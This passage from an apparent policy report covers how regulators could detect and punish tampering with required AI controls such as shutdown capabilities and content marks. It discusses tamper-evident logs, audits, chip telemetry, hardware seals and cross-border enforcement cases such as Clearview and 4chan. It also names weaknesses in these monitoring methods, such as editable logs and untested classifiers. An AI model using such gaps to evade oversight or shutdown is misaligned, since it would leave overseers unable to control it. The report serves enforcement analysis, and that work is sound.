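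**Marks that show alteration** apply the same idea to a file. An image generator can attach a signed record containing the picture's fingerprint, which no longer matches if someone edits the picture. Anyone with a copy of the file can check for a mismatch, and companies already use the technique. A mismatch shows that the file changed but not who changed it. If someone removes the whole record, the best remaining evidence may be the provider's log showing that the file had a mark when it left the service.

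Logs and telemetry can show when a control was turned off and which account did it, which is why the Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve its telemetry after an emergency order. Logging is routine, but the suspect usually holds the logs and may be able to edit them. One remedy is to send a copy of each entry to an outsider as the system writes it. Another is to include a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that anyone who changes an old entry must rebuild every later one to hide the change. This second method is less useful if the company can rebuild all the entries and nobody else has a copy.

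Cloud companies already keep their own records of which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they take, because they need this for billing and to run their services. Ansari rates such records as usable for monitoring now. If a developer told the government that it had shut a model down, but its cloud provider's records showed the same chips still running at full power, the developer would have to explain the discrepancy. However, each provider's records cover only its own cloud, and they don't cover a company's own data centres.

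Software can also infer what the chips are doing from signals such as power and memory use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training this way with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against someone trying to disguise the work.

**Audits** can reveal things that no device records, such as whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alert. Auditors see the confidential evidence, while the public usually gets a summary. Brundage and colleagues divide AI audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as the next goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on what the company tells them. The top two weren't yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, and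 only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A clean audit today is therefore weak evidence against tampering by a company that wanted to hide it.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software, and they want findings to expire automatically when the conditions they were based on change. Illinois's annual audits, which start in 2028, could miss that a company had turned off a safeguard for 30 days in the spring. Reading the whole year's logs would help auditors catch this, which is another reason to require companies to keep them.

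Inspections are the most mature method for detecting tampering with hardware, and they need no new technology. An inspector can count the chips, compare serial numbers and see whether someone has opened a sealed case, and the inspector's notes and photographs belong to the authority. But inspections take a lot of staff time and can't monitor continuously, so unannounced visits are probably better than scheduled ones.

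**Whistleblowers** are often the only people who know why a control was off, and their evidence can decide a case that depends on intent. For example, an engineer might have the message in which a manager told the team to disable a filter before a launch. Reporting it carries serious personal risk. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report certain dangers, but it doesn't pay them.

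Rewards for tips are well established in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose information leads to a successful case with sanctions over $1 million. On a $60 million penalty, that would be $6 million to $18 million. California's $150,000 penalty would be too small to qualify for a reward under the same rule. A low penalty can therefore make detection less likely as well as the offence cheaper. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA pay up to $10,000, which isn't much for a mechanic who would lose a job by talking. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed percentage-based rewards for tips about export control violations, which might suit chip smuggling particularly well because so many people handle the goods.

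Rewards for whistleblowers attract weak or malicious tips, and a defence lawyer will tell the jury that the main witness stands to make millions. Rewards are easier to justify if the whistleblower has to bring documents that an investigator can check.

### When the suspect owns the hardware

A control that is secure against hackers on the internet may not be secure against the company that owns the chips. Most computer security assumes that the attacker is remote, but a company that wants to defeat a required control on its own chips has them in its own building, with as much time and privacy as it needs.

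O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, say governments will need strong protection against physical attack, possibly even attacks backed by a state's resources, if they want to rely on hardware controls. Some existing features fall well short of that. AI chips already count their calculations, but Ansari considers those counters the weakest option for policing an uncooperative owner, because their designers intended them for debugging and made them accessible through the chip's firmware.

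One proposal would put a separate processor inside a protective enclosure to check what the AI chip is doing. If someone broke in, the processor would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. The proposal's designers are confident that some version would work, but they expect that strong physical security could take several years to achieve. Ansari cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that replacing enough old chips with new ones would take another four years. A law passed now that depended on such hardware might not work fully until the 2030s.

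Ansari argues that regulators need only hardware that nobody can break into without leaving a trace, roughly like the seals international nuclear inspectors use. This seems right, and it also makes the law simpler, because if a statute forbids breaking the seal, a prosecutor doesn't have to work out what the owner did inside. The statute would need an exception for repairs by authorised technicians, and inspectors would have to check the seals often enough to find the broken ones.

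Neither approach helps with an open-weight model on a home computer, where there's no seal, no verifier and usually no log.

### Missing records and false ones

A regulator can prove a record-keeping failure by showing that the law required a log for a given date and that the company can't produce it. Tampering is harder to prove, because the regulator has to show that the control was working, that someone disabled it, who did it, and often what they knew. This is why record-keeping duties are useful for enforcement, and why the EU lets the Commission fine an AI provider for withholding documents even if the Commission never learns what they contained.

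The penalty for missing records, however, has to be large enough to remove the incentive to delete them. Suppose the invented firm's log would prove a $60 million violation. If losing a log costs only $1 million, and without the log the chance of proving the violation falls to one in a hundred, the firm can expect to pay $1.6 million if it deletes the log and $60 million if it keeps it.

Setting both penalties at $60 million would remove that incentive, but it would be very harsh on a firm whose server crashed. It would be better to make the penalty depend on why the record is missing. Similarly, in American federal civil cases, if a party deliberately destroyed electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge may presume that it was unfavourable to that party. Such presumptions are harder for prosecutors to use.

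Patterns in missing data can help separate accidents from concealment. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether air monitors went offline more often when local governments were forecasting bad air. A Jersey City monitor that people suspected officials of switching off during a 2013 traffic jam collected 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, the method found clusters with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas. An analysis by the EPA's inspector general, described in Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026), found that soot levels rose by about 4% when some daily monitors were down.

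The rules made this easier, because American monitors can typically miss up to 25% of their required readings each quarter, and federal regulators have treated the missing days as if they were like the rest. An AI regulator could avoid that mistake by comparing gaps in a company's safety logs with the dates of its product launches, largest training runs and riskiest tests. Busy days can also overload a logging system, and a suspicious pattern wouldn't prove who was responsible, but it would give investigators a place to start.

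Falsifying a record is worse than losing it. A gap warns the regulator that something may be wrong, whereas a false log or attestation leads it to stop looking. False records also make honest ones less valuable, because auditors, customers and courts can no longer take them at face value. Intent is usually easier to prove too, since a control can fail by accident, but it's hard to accidentally sign a statement that a model was shut down while it was still running. Someone may have signed in good faith after a colleague misled them, so the offence should require the person to have known that the record was false.

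US law already covers part of this. Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation or the work of a federal agency can bring up to 20 years in prison, and Volkswagen's false statements were central to its guilty plea. A separate offence would matter most where no federal agency is involved, such as when a developer gives false logs to a private auditor under a state law. It should also cover deliberately destroying logs, or people would delete records instead of forging them. Its maximum penalty should stay in line with the one for disabling the safeguard itself, so that prosecutors have no reason to stretch it, as they did with the monitoring offence for diesel trucks.

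## How could sanctions be enforced across borders?

A country can often apply its AI law to people abroad, but it can rarely collect a fine or make an arrest there without the other country's help. Penalties for tampering with required controls therefore work best against people and companies with money, staff or customers in the country that imposes them.

### Making law, judging cases and enforcing the result

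International lawyers distinguish three powers of a state. It prescribes when it makes laws about people's conduct, adjudicates when its courts or regulators judge someone, and enforces when it takes money, closes a business or arrests a person. Extraterritorial reach, which means applying a country's law to conduct or people outside it, mostly concerns the power to prescribe.

In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected, but the Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey was free to apply its criminal law to the collision. The court also held that no state may exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, so Turkey could punish the officer only because he had come ashore.

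A state needs some connection to conduct in order to regulate it. Territory is the least disputed connection, and a state can also regulate its own nationals anywhere. Under the effects principle, it can regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, such as price-fixing by foreign companies. Under the protective principle, it can punish foreigners for acts abroad that threaten the state itself, such as forging its currency.

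Treaties often list the grounds on which a country can claim jurisdiction over a crime. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires its members to establish jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory, ships and aircraft. It also lets them establish jurisdiction over crimes committed by or against their nationals, or against the state itself.

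The EU AI Act bases its jurisdiction on territory and effects. It applies to providers anywhere that put an AI system on the EU market, and to foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output in the EU. It could therefore cover a Canadian firm that runs its AI software in Toronto and sends a ranking of job applicants to an employer in Berlin.

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does so by protecting foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communications. US export controls still apply to a chip after it moves from one country to another. California's content-marking law, which lost its million-user threshold in September 2026, applies to image, video and audio generators that are publicly accessible in the state, apparently wherever their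 producers are.

Someone who publishes a model online may be subject to dozens of countries' laws at once, but few of those countries can do much about a breach.

### Extradition when only one country requires the control

Extradition means handing a person over to another country for trial or punishment. Treaties commonly require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries, usually with a maximum sentence of at least a year. Most AI laws now in force carry only civil penalties, so a country can't use them to request extradition.

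Suppose country A makes it a crime to disable a required control, and the suspect lives in country B, which doesn't require the control. Courts look at what the person did, so the crime doesn't need to have the same name in both countries. But it isn't clear how much of A's law a court in B should take into account.

A Canadian court faced a similar question after police in Vancouver arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, in 2018. American prosecutors accused her of misleading the bank HSBC about Huawei's business in Iran, which put the bank at risk of breaking US sanctions. Canada had no equivalent sanctions by then, so her lawyers argued against extradition on the grounds that her conduct wouldn't have been a crime there. The judge ruled in 2020 that the accusation was essentially fraud, and that she could consider the American sanctions to understand why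 the alleged lie put the bank at risk. Meng returned to China in 2021 after a deal with the American prosecutors.

In 2008, Britain's highest court refused to allow the extradition of Ian Norris, the former head of the engineering company Morgan Crucible, to the United States on a price-fixing charge, because price-fixing alone hadn't been a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct. British courts did allow his extradition for obstructing the American investigation, and an American judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

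Removing a shutdown capability from one's own copy of a model is more like price-fixing in the Norris case. If country B doesn't require the capability, it has no matching crime. A reseller who falsely tells a customer that the controls are intact is more like Meng, because lying for money is a crime almost everywhere. So is forging an attestation to win a contract, or breaking into a developer's servers to disable a control. Prosecutors seeking extradition would therefore do better to charge the lie or the break-in than the tampering.

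Differences between national laws can block extradition, but countries have removed this obstacle for other kinds of law. Under a 1978 protocol to the European extradition convention, a country that has accepted it can't refuse to extradite someone for a tax offence just because it doesn't levy the same kind of tax. No extradition treaty seems to have a similar rule for AI controls.

Under the European arrest warrant, EU courts don't check dual criminality for 32 categories of crime if the country that wants the suspect can punish the crime with three years or more in prison. One category is "computer-related crime", which might include tampering with an AI control.

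Extradition can fail even when both countries treat the conduct as a crime. China and Russia don't surrender their own nationals, and France generally surrenders its own only within the EU. American prosecutors accused Lauri Love of hacking government agencies, but in 2018 the English High Court refused to extradite him, partly because of his health and partly because Britain could try him.

### Getting evidence from abroad

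An investigator in one country may need a reseller's emails, payment records or server logs that are held in another. Police can't simply take them, so governments use mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities collect evidence for another.

The Budapest Convention is useful here because its members must help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime, not only the hacking offences it lists. They can often still refuse if the conduct is not a crime in both countries. The United States, Britain and most EU countries belong to it, but China and Russia do not. Kazakhstan's president signed the law ratifying it on 12 October 2026, according to lifenews.kz's *Казахстан укрепляет международное сотрудничество в борьбе с киберпреступностью* (2026).

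The UN Convention against Cybercrime might eventually cover those two countries, but it isn't in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatories on 4 December. The United States hasn't signed. The convention needs 40 ratifications and has three, which the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia planned to submit the convention for ratification by the end of 2026, with reservations.

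The convention would help identify an anonymous reseller. Each member would have to let its authorities order any company offering services on its territory to hand over subscriber information. Authorities would also need the power to make people preserve data for up to 90 days, with the option to renew the order. A country that refused to extradite a suspect solely because of nationality would have to be able to prosecute that person itself.

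But the convention covers crimes such as hacking and online fraud, not tampering with a control on one's own machine. It provides for sharing electronic evidence of other crimes only if they carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ten-year sentences in the proposed FRONTIER Act would meet that threshold, but civil penalties would not.

The early ratifications also come with conditions. Azerbaijan will treat unauthorised access as a crime only if the person got past security measures with a dishonest purpose, and data interference only if it caused serious harm. Vietnam will use the convention as a basis for extradition only with countries that do the same. A United Nations negotiating draft would have treated dual criminality as met even if two countries classified or named the offence differently, but that kind of rule doesn't help when one country has no such crime.

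Governments are already discussing additions to the UN Cybercrime Convention, and will meet in January to consider negotiating a protocol. As Anjum and Abdalla explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026), China wants to criminalise the intentional spreading of false information using AI. It also proposes liability for companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services when they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's much longer list of proposals includes criminal uses of AI and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computer systems.

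The EU wants any new crimes to be narrow and specific to computers. Britain wants governments to first show that the convention is insufficient and that no other treaty fills the gap. Anjum and Abdalla share this caution and argue that using AI doesn't automatically turn an act into a new kind of crime.

They are right about most misuse of AI, since fraud is still a crime when a chatbot writes the emails. But existing treaties don't cover tampering by a system's owner, and neither do China's and Russia's proposals, as they describe them. A treaty would also be premature while so few countries punish such tampering at home.

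### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Courts generally don't enforce another country's criminal, tax or regulatory penalties. "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another," the American chief justice John Marshall wrote in 1825. Courts enforce private judgments more readily. Under a 2019 treaty on civil and commercial judgments, British courts must generally enforce an EU court's award for breach of contract, though they need not enforce one for infringing intellectual property. A €15 million fine may therefore be uncollectable in a country where a customer could collect €15,000 in damages.

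A regulator can still enforce a penalty against a company that has assets in its jurisdiction. The European Commission can enforce its fines in any EU country, so a large American developer with European offices and revenue would find it hard to avoid paying one.

The facial recognition company Clearview AI has no such presence. It is based in New York and built a database of more than 60 billion images by copying photographs from the internet, including pictures of millions of Europeans. Data protection regulators have fined it repeatedly.

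| Country | Fine | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Nothing |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | Nothing |
| France | €20 million (2022), plus €5.2 million for not complying (2023) | Nothing |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Nothing |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Under appeal |

Clearview paid none of its EU fines, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group whose claim was reported in TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* (2025). Clearview also never appointed a representative in the EU, though data protection law required it to, according to Lupa.cz's *60 miliard tváří*.

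Noyb has filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where executives can be personally liable and might go to jail. A conviction might make it risky for them to travel in Europe, but it probably wouldn't get them extradited, because the United States has no general crime of breaking data protection law.

The British case against Clearview has lasted more than four years without reaching the question of payment. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, had no power to fine the company. A higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes the appeal that followed, which the court heard from 19 to 21 October 2026. No judgment seems to have appeared by early December.

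Clearview argues that the law covers foreign companies only if they monitor people's behaviour themselves. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* reports that, according to Clearview's lawyer, 190 of the company's 236 clients are police, federal investigators or military bodies, and the rest work in law enforcement or national security. The Commissioner replies that collecting and organising the photographs is itself monitoring. Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, adds that a private company can't claim the immunity of the governments it serves.

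A foreign company that sells models without required controls could similarly argue that only its customers do anything the law regulates. Even if the Commissioner wins, Clearview's money will still be in New York.

### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has had similar trouble with required controls. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography websites to check users' ages, and sites that host user posts to assess the risk of illegal content. One of Ofcom's first targets was 4chan, an American message board with about 20 million monthly visitors. About 7% of them are in the UK, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026).

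Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring its requests for information. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* reports a further £520,000 in fines in March 2026: £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for not assessing risks and £20,000 for defects in its terms of service. According to Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026), 4chan could also face penalties of £800 a day from 2 April to 1 June, or about £48,000 in total. 4chan refused to pay.

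In August 2025, the forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in Washington. They argued that the UK's Online Safety Act violated their constitutional rights and that Ofcom should have served its orders through the US–UK mutual legal assistance treaty, not by email. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that he found Ofcom protected by sovereign immunity, which generally shields foreign governments from lawsuits. The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator* quotes him as saying that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

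The dismissal helped 4chan in one respect, because the judge also discussed what would happen if Ofcom tried to collect. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), a triumphant post by 4chan's lawyer, includes the passages. The judge wrote that American courts generally don't enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and don't necessarily have to enforce foreign penal judgments at all. These remarks weren't part of the decision and don't bind other courts, but Ofcom would be unlikely to get much help from an American court.

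Ofcom has collected very little of the money it is owed in fines. LBC reported after the March decision that the regulator had issued almost £5.5 million in fines and could confirm payment of only £55,000, or 1%. On 20 October its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid two of eleven fines, according to a news report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites that hadn't paid had blocked British visitors, and three hadn't changed anything. Ofcom had counted 16 fines in March, so Dawes may have been counting decisions instead of separate penalties. She accepted that, if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom might reach a point where "we won't be able to recover that money".

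But the share of fines paid is a poor measure of whether a law works. In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 and announced that the site had introduced age checks. By March, nearly 80% of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain had them. Even Byrne says that only four of the roughly 200 American platforms Ofcom wrote to refused to cooperate, and all four were his clients. Some sites blocked British visitors, which also achieved most of what the Act was meant to do in Britain.

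The United States may make collection harder still. According to Tsai, two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators that censor them, by removing the regulators' immunity. A regulator that fined an American company for leaving out AI content marks could face the same free-speech objections, because a compulsory label is a form of compelled speech. An order to keep a working shutdown capability would be easier to defend against those objections.

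### Pressure that needs no foreign help

A regulator that can't collect abroad can put pressure on people and businesses at home that the foreign company needs.

| Measure | Who has to act | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a local representative | The foreign company | Companies that want to sell openly | Companies that ignore the law won't appoint one |
| Removal from app stores, cloud services and model hosts | A few large intermediaries | Products that depend on one platform | Copies remain available elsewhere |
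| Domain seizure | The registry that manages the address | Websites with addresses managed at home | The site can move to a new address |
| Blocking payments and websites | Banks, card companies, internet providers | Paid services with many local users | Some users will get around the block |
| Customs controls | Customs officers | Chips, robots, printers | Downloads don't go through customs |
| Exclusion from public contracts | Government buyers | Companies that sell to governments | No effect on anyone else |
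| Liability for local customers | Regulators and courts | Businesses | Private users, and buyers who didn't know |

**Local representatives** give regulators a domestic contact for a foreign company. The EU AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models and high-risk systems to appoint one, but exempts most open-weight models. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires larger foreign companies to name a local agent. A representative doesn't necessarily have to pay the company's fines, though. In 2021 the English High Court held that a representative under data protection law wasn't liable for the foreign company's breaches.

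**App store restrictions** have worked against a company that wanted to stay in the market. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea after the privacy regulator raised concerns about personal data. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website remained available. DeepSeek appointed a local agent and revised its practices, and the app returned in April without the regulator having to collect a fine in China.

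A regulator can also act against whoever hosts a model or rents out the computers it runs on. Gomes lists both as possible targets but doubts that any single country can contain an open-weight model, because people elsewhere can copy and share it.

Whether a court can order a **domain seizure** depends on where the registry is. An American company manages every address ending in .com, so an American court can order it to hand one over even if the owner and the servers are abroad. In 2012 American prosecutors seized the gambling company Bodog's .com address, which was registered through a Canadian firm, but the business continued under other addresses. Microsoft also seized a website in its Storm-2139 suit.

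**Blocking** is more drastic. Ofcom can ask a court to make payment and advertising companies drop a site, or make internet providers block it. Byrne says 4chan has already "priced that in". A block also cuts off lawful users, which would matter more for a popular AI service than for a message board.

Governments can use **public contracts** to require controls without passing a law. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires suppliers to test generative AI before release and again after major updates. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to use an assessment framework that covers whether a system can be shut down without resisting. A supplier in any country could lose the sale if it removed that capability.

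**Local customers** are often the easiest to penalise. Sweden's data protection regulator fined the country's police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview. The police were based in Sweden, could pay the fine and had reason to obey. Penalising customers also cuts the foreign company's income, but this would have little further effect on Clearview in Europe, because the company no longer sells there and only collects photographs.

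### What twenty jurisdictions can do

Most countries have to rely on measures like these because the companies that train the most powerful models are based elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in twenty places that host no such company, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya, and finds that only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law.

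Eleven of the twenty have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the European Commission's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some of the world's most capable models, but only those that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a company to change them. If it discovered that a developer had disabled a safeguard, it could publish the finding or tell the government.

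The strictest bans are the least likely to specify how breaches will be detected. Schwab and colleagues counted 39 absolute prohibitions, of which 27 name no means of detection. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans are more often part of regulatory systems that already have inspectors. Relying on complaints may fail when someone quietly removes a control, because there may be no victim to complain.

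Few of the twenty provisions would help detect a missing shutdown capability. Only four, three in New South Wales and one in India, call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, and none of the four is a general duty on developers.

The survey is a working draft with data from July 2026. Because it counts provisions, it can make a country with one strong law look weaker than one with ten vague guidelines. The finding about the eleven jurisdictions covers only bodies that evaluate AI, and a privacy regulator or a court may have much stronger powers, as DeepSeek found in South Korea.

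A large market can sometimes make enforcement abroad unnecessary, because companies build its rules into the product they sell everywhere. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen with AI. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that it won't, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and prepare the extra paperwork only for Europe. They also cite a reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so separate versions for each market would cost too much. The reply is more convincing for safeguards that developers train into a model than for content marks, which a company could perhaps switch on for one country and off for another.

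### Reaching the four people

Suppose a developer and a customer are in country A, which requires a shutdown capability and content marks and punishes their removal with a fine. A reseller in country B removed both with a tool written by a programmer in country C. Neither B nor C requires either control.

A can reach the customer most easily. It can search a business customer's offices, order the business to stop using the model, and fine the business if it had a duty to keep the controls. A private customer who didn't know the controls were missing has probably done nothing wrong. But the customer's invoices, emails and copy of the model may be the best evidence against the reseller, and A can get them without help from abroad.

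The developer is also within A's reach, but it obeyed the law. It can help by closing the reseller's account and handing over its records. If the reseller accepted its terms, the developer can also sue for breach of contract, and B's courts would be more likely to enforce a judgment in that case than A's fine.

Country A can lawfully apply its rules to **the reseller** because the reseller sold the product to someone in A, and it can try the case even if the reseller doesn't turn up. Country B's courts almost certainly won't collect the fine, but A can take any money the reseller keeps in A, get the product removed from app stores and hosting sites there, and order payment companies to stop handling its sales. These measures would mainly hurt resellers who depend on customers in A.

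Countries don't extradite people for violations punished only by a fine. But if the reseller told the customer that the model complied with country A's law, A could charge the reseller with fraud and ask country B for extradition. Hacking into the developer's servers would also be grounds for extradition in most countries. If the reseller did neither, B has no equivalent crime in its own law and little reason to help.

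The answer changes if A and B are both in the EU, because the AI Act's marking duty applies directly in both. B's regulator could then fine the reseller and order the product off sale. China would be another exception for the marks, because it bans anyone from maliciously deleting the labels its own rules require. But its police would be enforcing Chinese law and might not act on a label that only A requires.

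**The programmer** is the hardest to reach. If the programmer wrote the tool for this reseller and knew its purpose, A could treat the programmer as an accomplice, but the fine would be just as hard to collect in C. If the programmer published the tool for free and never heard of the reseller, A has only a weak connection to the conduct, and many legal systems wouldn't hold the programmer responsible.

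People accused of breaking a country's law from abroad can be arrested if they travel there. The Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov had helped write software that removed the copy protection from Adobe's electronic books, which was legal in Russia. American police arrested him in 2001 after he spoke at a conference in Las Vegas. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him and tried his employer, ElcomSoft, under the American anti-circumvention law. The judge held that the law applied because the company had sold the program to Americans over the internet. The jury acquitted ElcomSoft in 2002 because it wasn't convinced that the company had known it was breaking the law.

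ElcomSoft charged money and used an American company to take the payments. But a programmer who stays in C and gives the tool away has no sales to block or income to seize, so A could probably do little more than have copies removed from sites within its borders.
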